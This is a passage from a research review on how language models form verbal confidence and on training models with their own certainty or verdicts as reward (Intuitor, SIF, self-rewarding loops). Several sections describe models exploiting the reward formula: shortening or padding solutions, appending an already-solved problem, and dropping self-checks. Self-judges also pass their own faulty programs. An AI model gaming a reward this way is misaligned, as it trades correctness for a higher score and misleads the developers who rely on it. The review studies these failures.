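Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none. Activations at the two positions had shifted about equally far from normal, so the difference is unlikely to be a side effect of unnatural activity.

These results leave open whether the newline carries information about confidence or only the answer, from which the model works out its confidence later. In the swapping experiment, the researchers tested this by replacing the newline activation with one from a different question, while keeping the question and answer in the prompt the same. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a confident answer, and activations from a high-confidence question raised the rating of a doubtful one. Both changes were larger than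 those caused by swaps between questions with similar confidence, so the newline must carry something about confidence that transfers from one question to another.

A token draws on earlier tokens through attention, which researchers can block between chosen positions. Kumaran and colleagues did this with a shorter prompt, to which the model replied with a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from the colon to the newline changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking it from the newline to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers suggests that information passes from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

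Kumaran and colleagues describe the newline as the dominant route, but not the only one. In the longer prompt, blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings, and 40% still changed when the researchers restored only the newline's access. Some of the evaluation may therefore happen while the model processes the rating instructions. The prompt also begins by saying that the model will see an answer it gave earlier, which could itself hint that an evaluation is coming. The researchers found similar signals in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, though, replacing the newline's activation with an average had no effect beyond the control, probably because the written reasoning carried the same information.

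### What log-probability leaves unexplained

To compare verbal confidence with log-probability, Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways. These were the mean, the lowest, the highest, the variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. They then predicted Gemma's ratings from these summaries, with and without the newline activations, and calculated

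extra share = R²(summaries and activations) − R²(summaries alone)

where R² is the share of the variation in ratings that a regression predicts on questions it was not fitted to. The lowest log-probability was the best single predictor, at 10.1%, and the mean predicted 8.4%. All six together predicted 10.0%. Adding the newline activations raised the total by 38 percentage points, to about 48%.

A simple readout should not leave so much unexplained. Steering, patching or overwriting the position just before the answer also had no effect on the ratings, even though the activations there determine the answer's first token. This is further evidence against a simple readout.

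But the extra 38 points do not measure how good the evaluation is. The newline activations help produce the rating, so they will predict it even if they contain mistakes. They also come from the same run of the model as the rating, whereas the log-probabilities came from the earlier run in which Gemma wrote the answer. The six summaries describe only the answer, so a cue such as how familiar the question looks would count towards the activations' share, even though it might have as much to do with fluency as log-probability does.

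Gemma seems to evaluate its answers separately from their probabilities, but the additional information did not make its ratings more accurate than log-probability. Mean log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for verbal confidence.

### Confidence and commitment

In a second paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested what verbal confidence predicts, if not mainly correctness. Commitment means a model's readiness to stand by its answer. In the first phase, a model answered a multiple-choice question and then rated its confidence in a separate request. In the second phase, it saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". This prompt did not include the earlier rating, and the earlier prompts had not mentioned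 the choice.

The main comparison was with calibrated log-probability, computed from the log-probabilities ℓ of the answer options:

confidence = exp(ℓ of chosen option / T) / Σ exp(ℓ of each option / T)

The temperature T, fitted on separate questions, makes the overall level of confidence more realistic. For example, a T of 5 reduces raw odds of 148 to 1 between two options to about 2.7 to 1. The fitted temperatures ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme.

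The table shows the AUROC for correctness in the four models that answered without reasoning first. The verbal ratings used the same ten classes as before. SimpleQA contains factual questions, here with four options, and MMLU-Pro contains harder science and mathematics questions with ten options.

| Model | SimpleQA: log-probability, verbal | MMLU-Pro: log-probability, verbal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.62, 0.56 | 0.67, 0.60 |
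| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.80, 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74, 0.59 | 0.73, 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.73, 0.56 | 0.71, 0.65 |

Log-probability predicted correctness better than verbal confidence did in every case, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65. Verbal confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted correctness. The difference in AUROC ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. For log-probability, the median difference was only about 0.02.

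This difference alone does not show that verbal confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, the rating predicts the decision perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that log-probability could account for, by fitting a straight line that predicted each rating from log-probability and subtracting the predicted rating from the actual one. If two answers had the same log-probability but the model rated one "highly likely" and the other "unlikely", the first would have the larger remainder.

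The part of verbal confidence that log-probability could not account for had almost no relation to correctness. Its median AUROC across the eight combinations of model and question set was 0.49, with a range of 0.40 to 0.58. But it did predict the later decision, with a median of 0.64 and a range of 0.54 to 0.77. The part of log-probability that verbal confidence could not account for predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

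Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence includes a component specific to commitment. Random error in the rating would not predict a decision made in a separate request, but systematic error could. If something about a question makes the model overconfident, it could raise the rating and also make the model more likely to show the answer. The rating would then have an extra component that predicts the decision but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. "Commitment" therefore describes what this component predicts without explaining its origin, and a misleading sense of familiarity is one possible source. Kumaran leaves open which cues go into the rating, but mentions counterparts of fluency and ease of generation as candidates.

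The wording of the second prompt strongly affected how often models withheld answers. The standard version warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without this warning, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers, down from 72%. Verbal confidence still predicted the decision to withhold better than correctness did in nearly every case, so the result does not depend on the warning.

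### How the two papers fit together

Kumaran also examined activations in Gemma 4 right after the answer, before the prompt about withholding it appeared. A probe trained on these activations predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached about 0.66. The two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the activations. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the probe for the decision reached 0.68. Most of the signal therefore appeared after the model had answered. Gemma 3 gave similar results.

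The first paper had found the confidence signal at this same position. Together, the papers suggest that a model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete, then uses that evaluation both to rate its confidence and to decide whether to stand by the answer. The first paper describes the evaluation as a judgment of how well the answer fits the question. Given the second paper, that description seems too favourable, because the evaluation is much more closely related to what the model will do than to whether the answer is right.

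Steering provides some causal evidence for this link. Kumaran took the direction associated with verbal confidence in Gemma 4 and removed the part it shared with the direction for log-probability. Steering the activations towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model withhold more answers. Steering them towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 withheld only 15% of its answers without steering. Kumaran did not try this in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate cleanly. The internal evidence in both papers comes largely from Gemma models and overlapping research teams, so it needs replication in other models and by other teams.

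### When the fluency-like signal is the better guide

The first paper's results show that verbal confidence is more than a readout of fluency. In these tests, however, the fluency-like signal was the better guide to truth, and the part of verbal confidence that differed from it carried almost no information about correctness, so departing from fluency does not in itself make verbal confidence more accurate.

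This advantage may not extend to longer answers. Multiple-choice tests compare the log-probabilities of a few option labels, so smooth wording can hardly affect the result, but the average log-probability of a long answer mostly reflects its wording.

Rating scales also put verbal confidence at a disadvantage. Cacioli cites a 2026 study by Dai in which more than 78% of ratings from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. When Kumaran used such a scale, Gemma 4 gave over 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers a rating of 100. Ties like these pull the AUROC towards 0.5. But they would also make the ratings worse at predicting the decision to withhold an answer, so they do not explain why verbal confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness.

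Results differed for reasoning models. Their written reasoning often makes one option almost certain before they state an answer, so the probability of that option contains little information about remaining uncertainty. Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off near its end in some tests and measured the option probabilities there. Even so, verbal confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability did in four of the seven cases where both were available. For Qwen 3 235B on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.70 for verbal confidence and 0.54 for log-probability. In 15 of 16 cases, reasoning models' verbal confidence still predicted whether they would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

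A model can also rate its effort, which is closer to processing ease than confidence is. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models completed 38 kinds of task and rated each response from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, ability and effort. For each model, the scale that best predicted failure had an AUROC that was, on average, 0.07 to 0.10 higher than that of the confidence scale. Picking the best of seven scales after seeing the results would produce some advantage by chance, but effort was most often the best predictor. Adding effort to confidence also improved prediction more than adding any other scale.

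Models that reported more effort were more likely to have failed, so reported ease was a useful sign of success. Effort ratings predicted success best on tasks that required reasoning, while ratings of ability and confidence were better predictors when the model mainly had to recall facts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not claim that the ratings reflect real self-observation. A model can see its own response when it rates its effort, so it may be judging how long or complicated the response looks.

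### Confidence on familiar topics

If models treat familiarity as a sign that they know the answer, they should be too confident about wrong answers on familiar topics. Ni and colleagues compared two sets of 1,513 questions about celebrities and their parents. In one set, they asked who a celebrity's mother or father was. In the other, they named the parent, who was usually much less famous, and asked for a child. They assumed that the first kind of question was more common in training text. GPT-3.5 Turbo and an instruction-following version of GPT-3.5 stated whether they were certain of each answer.

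The published results make it possible to calculate how often each model called its right and wrong answers certain.

| Model and questions | Answers correct | Right answers called certain | Wrong answers called certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, familiar | 55% | 75% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct, rare | 15% | 90% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, familiar | 58% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, rare | 13% | 94% | 36% |

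When the question was familiar, both models were much more likely to be certain of a wrong answer and less likely to be certain of a right one. They were therefore worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on familiar questions. Treating the two labels as high and low confidence gives AUROCs of 0.80 on rare questions and 0.63 on familiar ones for the Instruct model, and 0.79 and 0.58 for Turbo.

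A famous name may lead a model to produce a plausible parent without recalling the right one, much as a name seen earlier on a list can mislead a person. But the questions also differed in other ways, since someone has only one biological mother but may have several children. A model probably needs a firm memory to name an obscure person's child correctly, which could explain why it was so certain about the few rare questions it got right. A better test of familiarity would change how often a name appears in the training data while keeping the questions the same.

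Ni and colleagues also report that log-probability showed more clearly what the models did not know on rare questions. This result is weaker than it looks. For each set of questions, they chose the log-probability cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones on a held-out sample. With this cutoff, the Instruct model's classifications on rare questions were correct 85.9% of the time. But the model got so few of these questions right that calling every answer uncertain would have been correct 84.6% of the time.

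More recent evidence suggests that how difficult a question looks strongly influences a model's confidence. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks before attempting them. On general-knowledge questions, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. This shared sense of difficulty correlated at 0.59 with how hard the models actually found the questions. The correlation fell to 0.23 on questions where the models differed both in whether they said they could answer and in whether they succeeded. Moran and Whiting think the models respond to surface cues like length, vocabulary and apparent complexity on these questions. An easy-looking question could therefore inflate confidence much as a familiar topic might, though the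 study did not vary topic familiarity directly.

### Whether models monitor their own knowledge

A model can predict its successes fairly well without knowing anything specific to itself, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for others. Moran and Whiting tested whether models have knowledge specific to themselves by comparing them in pairs. When one model said it could answer a question and the other said it could not, they checked whether the first was more likely to succeed.

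The connection was very weak. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, it averaged 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, and it disappeared among models with similar accuracy. An easier mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception, averaging 0.072, but the reasoning models often solved its problems while deciding whether they could. In those cases, their judgment came from the attempt and not from knowledge of their abilities.

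Other models' judgments often predicted a model's success better than its own did. Moran and Whiting asked Claude 3 Haiku the same confidence question 20 times for each general-knowledge item, and the share of "yes" replies predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.62. The average judgment of all the models scored 0.75. For GPT-4o, the gap was much smaller (0.73 against 0.75).

A model could fail this test and still have self-knowledge. Two models that know the same facts and monitor their knowledge perfectly would always give the same judgments, so the test would find no individual differences. Performance was also largely shared among the models tested. In addition, the test asked for a yes-or-no judgment before the model had an answer to assess. Kumaran's probes suggest that most of the relevant signal appears only after the answer, so a model that lacks self-knowledge beforehand may still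 be able to evaluate its answer afterwards.

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a small study. Nazzal wrote 45 artificial case descriptions and presented each in three formats. The model, GPT-4.1 nano, had to decide whether a patient's cognitive problems came from an Alzheimer-type disorder or depression, and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. On the 108 trials that had a correct answer, the model got 93.5% right, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.876. Confidence was about 5 points higher on correct answers even after Nazzal adjusted for the strength of the evidence in the case.

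That AUROC is based on only seven errors, all in cases where the evidence for an Alzheimer-type disorder was moderate and either conflicting or incomplete. Five of them occurred in the nine trials with conflicting evidence, where accuracy was 44% but average confidence was 73%. Missing information lowered the model's confidence, but conflicting information had no clear effect on it.

Nazzal presents the result as a challenge to Griot and colleagues (2025), who found that models lacked the metacognition needed for reliable medical reasoning. But the two studies tested different abilities. Griot and colleagues tested whether models could detect a missing correct option, an unanswerable question, or a gap in their own knowledge. Nazzal's prompts contained the evidence, and a model could do well by reporting lower confidence when the case looked less clear. That ability is useful in a medical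 assistant, but it does not require a model to detect the limits of its own knowledge.

A more accurate model does not necessarily have more informative confidence. GPT-4.1 mini made fewer errors than nano on Nazzal's cases, but its confidence had a lower AUROC (0.786). Cacioli found a similar mismatch in the log-probabilities of four small models on TriviaQA. Gemma 2 had the highest accuracy (63%) and the lowest AUROC, while the base version of Llama 3 had the lowest accuracy (48%) and the highest AUROC.

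An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported that less accurate models consistently had more informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew that claim after finding that the automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, often because the answer was inside a longer sentence. With corrected marks, less accurate models still mostly had more informative confidence on TriviaQA, but the two measures were unrelated on a second set of questions. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern.

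## Training a model on its own verdicts and certainty

An overconfident answer usually only misleads its readers. But if a developer rewards a model for confidence during training, the model also becomes more likely to give that answer again. Developers have tried such rewards because correct answers and software tests are expensive to produce, and for some problems nobody has them.

### Two training loops

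In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues used a model as its own judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop, in which the model trains on its own grades, then writes and grades new answers for the next round. Performance improved most in the early rounds and then levelled off. In the code experiments described earlier, many judges passed their own faulty programs more readily than those of other models, so in this loop they would be rewarding their own faults.

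Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, does without grades and rewards the model for being certain as it writes. At each training step, the model writes seven solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems. The program measures the self-certainty of every solution and compares it with the other solutions to the same problem:

advantage = (self-certainty − group average) / group standard deviation

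Training then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. This method of comparing answers within a group is called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). Developers normally use it with a program that checks the answers, but Intuitor never checks them. Because it compares solutions only with each other, some solution gets a positive advantage even when all seven are wrong.

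Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from uniform:

self-certainty = (1/L) Σ KL(U ‖ pᵢ) = −(1/(L × V)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log[V × pᵢ(j)]

Here L is the number of tokens in the solution, V is the vocabulary size, and pᵢ(j) is the probability the model gives to token j at position i. U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token a probability of 1/V. If the model gives all tokens equal probability, self-certainty is zero.

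With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. But probabilities of 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001 give 2.42, even though two tokens are almost equally likely. The formula averages over the whole vocabulary, so the result depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. It doesn't depend on which token the model then picks. Self-certainty is therefore related to, but different from, perplexity, which depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in the text.

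### Why certainty can help or harm

The effect of such training is easiest to see when the reward is simply an answer's log-probability under the starting model. The earlier derivation of sharpened probabilities then applies, with log-probability as the entire reward:

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

If β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.5, training cubes the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. The cubes are 0.216 and 0.064, so the wrong answer rises to 0.216/0.280, or about 0.77. A second round starting from the new model raises it to about 0.97. If the answer at 0.6 is right, the same steps make the model more accurate.

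Over many questions, the gains can outweigh the losses. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 70% of questions and 0.4 on the rest. At first, 54% of its answers are right. One round of training raises this to 61%, and further rounds bring it towards 70%, the share of questions on which the model's more likely answer is right. But the model also becomes almost certain of its wrong answers on the other 30%.

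Sharpening of this kind should make accuracy rise and then level off. It would not explain a drop below the starting accuracy.

### The early gains

Intuitor's first results were close to those of training with correct answers. The table shows accuracy after training on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting a program's output.

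| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 0.2% | 9.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct answers | 74.7% | 56.0% | 5.6% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Intuitor | 71.1% | 53.0% | 9.9% | 29.6% |

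Much of the smaller model's improvement probably came from answering coherently, which let it use what it had already learned. Before training, it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor sharply reduced this. The model is very unlikely to have learned school arithmetic from its own certainty.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested this by sorting Qwen2.5-3B's answers on MATH500 by both correctness and format. Over the first 20 steps of training on self-certainty, right answers in the requested format rose from 260 to 288. But right answers in any format went from 291 to 289, so the whole gain came from formatting. By step 40, only 261 answers were right.

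### The decline

Zhang and colleagues continued training for 80 steps. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 with self-certainty as the reward.

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
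| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Two models improved and then ended up worse than they began. The Instruct model, which already followed instructions well, only got worse. The model already trained heavily on mathematics kept improving.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of words like "wait", "but" and "maybe", which often introduce a check or a change of approach. The model's predictions are usually uncertain at these points, so leaving the words out raises its average certainty. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell by more than a third over 80 training steps.

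A polynomial division problem shows how this can help and then harm. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking it until it reached its output limit. After 40 steps of training with a related reward for low entropy (low uncertainty about the next token), it gave the right answer and stopped. After 80 steps, it added the x terms incorrectly and gave −5x + 3 without checking.

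### Shortened and repetitive answers

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. All five eventually failed, in different ways.

One reward was the probability of the whole solution, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token solution has a probability of 0.35 and a five-token solution has a probability of 0.59, so the shorter one gets a higher reward even though its tokens are no more predictable. The model trained on this reward wrote solutions that were too short.

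Two other rewards were the average negative entropy of the next-token predictions and the mean log-probability of the tokens, which the literature confusingly calls trajectory-level entropy. Averaging over tokens removes the direct advantage of short text but favors padding with predictable tokens. If a solution of 100 tokens has a mean log-probability of −0.5, adding 100 repetitive tokens at −0.01 raises the mean to about −0.26. Under each reward, the model filled its solutions with repetition.

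Self-certainty declined more slowly, as did majority voting, which rewards solutions whose final answer is the most common in the group. Among the many training settings that He and colleagues tried, even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident, but its preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. These results are close to what the cubed probabilities predict. The outcome depended largely on whether the solution with the highest reward was usually correct.

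In June 2026, Jin, Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on programming in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to write long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. All four of their certainty rewards were averages over tokens, so a shorter output did not by itself raise the reward. Yet by step 100, the model's outputs had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 under training with software tests.

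The same kind of reward had led to padding in mathematics. The starting model may explain the difference, since a model that initially writes thousands of tokens of hesitant reasoning can raise its average certainty by cutting the hesitant parts. Repetition increased here too, but remained a small part of the text.

Accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked early. The model trained with the entropy reward reached 16.6% at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that test-based training reached at step 100. The model trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Jin and colleagues also found that certainty had risen for both correct and incorrect programs, and that it distinguished between them less well than in the model trained with tests.

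Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH500, where the Intuitor model's certainty separated right from wrong answers better than that of a model trained on correct answers. The two results may come from different stages of the same process, since Jin and colleagues measured at step 105, after the outputs had collapsed.

### Rising certainty with no right answers

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most extreme decline. In one run, Intuitor trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, and between steps 30 and 80 average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.43% to zero. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy also fell to zero as its certainty rose.

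Sharpening cannot explain why accuracy fell to zero. A model that only became surer of its usual answers would still solve the nearly three quarters of problems where those answers had been right. The model must have started writing something different.

In one problem that involves listing the divisors of 284, the late Intuitor model calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 out of its list, checked the shortened list several times and got the problem wrong. Its self-certainty for this solution was 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the correct solution it had written earlier in training. The wrong solution was 3,641 tokens long, and the training runs cut responses off at 3,072 tokens, so some of the fall in accuracy may reflect answers the model never finished.

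The size of the collapse varies between runs. In another comparison by Lu and colleagues, Intuitor's accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%.

They also built a simple mathematical model in which accuracy rises and then falls. The first token is B, C or W, and only C is correct. The model's predictions for the next token are uniform after B, more certain after C and most certain after W. Training multiplies the probabilities of B, C and W by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ) respectively, where θ grows as training continues.

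| θ | B | C (right) | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2.2 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |

The right answer gains at first because it leads to more certain text than B does. It later loses to W, which leads to the most certain text. W was the least likely choice at the start, so this process differs from sharpening the model's initial preference. The example assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it shows only that such a collapse is possible. But it explains how the same reward for certainty can first improve a model and then ruin it.

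### Mistaking fluency for truth or exploiting a formula

Some of these failures have little to do with judging truth. Training exploits the reward formula when it favors changes to the text that would raise the reward regardless of the answer, such as shortening a solution to raise its total probability or padding it to raise its average probability.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model to increase its self-certainty, as measured by a fixed copy of the starting model. After about 100 steps, the model had learned to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. This raised its reward, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The problem did not appear in their runs when they updated the scoring model along with the model in training. Updating the scorer does not prevent every failure, however, because the later declines happened even though the certainty came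 from the model in training.

The single-problem runs that stayed wrong are better evidence of fluency taking the place of truth. In those runs, the reward favoured one solution over others to the same problem because it was more predictable to the model, and the model's certainty in a wrong answer increased. This resembles Koriat's finding that people are most confident in popular answers, including popular wrong ones. But nobody asked the model whether the answer was true; the developer used its certainty as a stand-in for correctness.

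The loss of "wait" and "but" has features of both. Cutting these words raises certainty whether or not a check would have found an error, so it is a form of exploitation. But the model still ends up accepting its first answer without checking, much as a person may when an answer comes to mind easily.

A training loop in which the model grades its own answers would be a more direct test, since the model gives an actual verdict. He et al. tried this with Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given result. Training on the model's own verdicts worked much better than training on mean log-probability. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to produce wrong solutions that it judged correct. Their accuracy later recovered, and the share of puzzles the model correctly solved kept rising throughout. An instruction-tuned version of the model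 improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

Countdown solutions are short and easy to check, so smooth wording could hardly have influenced the grades. The result is a good reason to train on verdicts rather than certainty where checking is easier than solving. Developers cannot infer from it what would happen with essays, or with programs whose faults the model tends to miss.

### What the guarantees cover

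Fu and colleagues published the strongest theoretical case for self-reward in February 2026. Their analysis uses log-probability as the reward, as in the numerical example, and not the written grades of the 2024 method. They describe the starting model by

κ₀ = average over prompts of 1 / p₀(most likely answer | prompt)

A model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 on every prompt has a κ₀ of 2, and a less decided model has a higher value. They prove that a single round of training can fail badly when κ₀ is large compared with the number of training examples. Over T rounds, with n pairs of answers in each, they show that

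P(top answer has probability ≤ 1 − δ) ≲ [1 / (γδ√n)] × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

where ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and δ is how far from certainty the top answer may remain. The last term shrinks exponentially as T grows, so the effect of an undecided starting model soon disappears.

The proof assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the top answer's probability is at least c and stays ahead of the runner-up's by a margin γ in log-probability. It also assumes that the model class can represent the best solution to the training objective, and that the penalty for moving away from the current model is suitably weak.

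The "top answer" is the one the model considers most likely, whether or not it is correct. A wrong answer that rises from 0.6 to 0.77 and then 0.97, as in the numerical example, therefore meets the theorem's criterion for success. Fu and colleagues explain why self-reward makes a model settle on an answer, but a developer needs separate evidence that the answer is right.

The bound is also weak for long texts. If a model's most likely answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With c at that value, γ at 1 and δ at 0.5, and ignoring the omitted factors, the bound is uninformative unless each round has more than 150,000 pairs, however many rounds there are.

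### When gains last

The starting model matters a great deal. When He and colleagues trained two related 1.5-billion-parameter models with majority voting, the base model's rewards were almost entirely inaccurate by step 200, while more than 80% of the rewards stayed accurate throughout for the version that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Even a good start may only delay the decline. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was still improving after 80 steps in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but it deteriorated in a 115-step run by Lu and colleagues with somewhat different settings.

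Researchers disagree about which property of the starting model determines how well this training works. Zhang et al. mixed the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in varying proportions and found that mixtures with higher initial entropy gained more. He et al. object that their own base models had higher entropy than the fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner. Both can be right, because a model with higher entropy has more to gain from becoming more certain, but how long the gains last may depend on how often its preferred answers are correct.

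A small training set also helps prevent collapse. Using majority voting and 600 training steps throughout, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but reward and accuracy diverged with 512 or more. They also trained a model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was nearly always wrong. The model became surer of those answers but still improved on separate competition problems. They suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, and they found that the model moved less from its starting point than with 512 problems.

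Briefly adapting a model to a small set of unlabelled test questions is therefore fairly safe, at least in mathematics. On code, Jin and colleagues found that training on 279 problems slowed the decline but did not stop it.

Another option is to stop early and switch to a better reward. Jin and colleagues took models trained on self-certainty and trained them for 40 more steps with software tests as the reward. When the switch came at step 50, accuracy reached 15.1%, about the same as training with tests from the beginning (15.4%). When it came at step 105, accuracy reached only 12.0%. A short period of self-reward may save some of the work of writing tests, but it did not produce a better model.

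### Selective feedback

Lu and colleagues tried to keep certainty as the reward but use it more cautiously. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), ranks the tokens in each solution from most to least certain and averages certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens spread across the ranking. One solution beats another if it is more certain in at least eight of the ten windows. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others in its group, and 0 otherwise. SIF ignores solutions shorter than 550 tokens and skips a problem if all remaining solutions get the same reward.

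A few extremely certain passages therefore cannot make a solution win, and a short solution cannot win at all. The table compares average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The SIF figures are from the end of training, while those for Intuitor and training on correct answers are from each run's best checkpoint.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best | SIF, final | Correct answers, best |
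|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF did better than training on correct answers for both Qwen models. This is surprising because SIF uses no correct answers. The comparison runs may have had poorly suited settings, or SIF may have improved format and length as much as reasoning.

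Simpler changes did not prevent the collapse. Discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of solutions at random left Qwen3-1.7B with final accuracies of 0%, 3% and 15%. Rewarding only the two most certain solutions in each group raised its peak accuracy to 75.9%, but accuracy ended at 6.1%. Each figure comes from a single run. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.7% with SIF and from 69.2% to 65.2% with Intuitor with just SIF's length rule added.

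The filter favours correct solutions only slightly. Late in training, 73.3% of the solutions that SIF kept were right, compared with 71.1% of all solutions. Its stability therefore probably comes more from blocking degenerate text than from removing wrong answers. If a wrong solution has higher certainty than the right one in most windows, SIF still rewards it.

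## Correcting judges and confidence reports

Selective feedback blocks some bad rewards but does not change the model's judgment. Other researchers have tried to correct that judgment by making a judge rely less on predictability or by making a model's confidence more informative. Using panels of judges or disguising authorship mainly addresses self-preference instead.

### Scoring likelihood bias

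*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) tested an early correction on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, both now obsolete. Both models rated texts from two tasks. In data-to-text, a system turns database entries into English sentences. People had rated 2,846 of these texts on five qualities, including fluency and data coverage (whether the text includes all the data). In grammar correction, people had rated 4,221 corrected sentences for grammar and fluency.

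The researchers computed two numbers for each text:

likelihood score = log p(text | input, task description)

unfairness score = judge's rating − human rating

They first rescaled the two sets of ratings to the same mean and range, so a positive unfairness score means the judge overrated the text. The bias score is the rank correlation between likelihood and the unfairness score across all texts. It is 1 if the unfairness score always rises with likelihood, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

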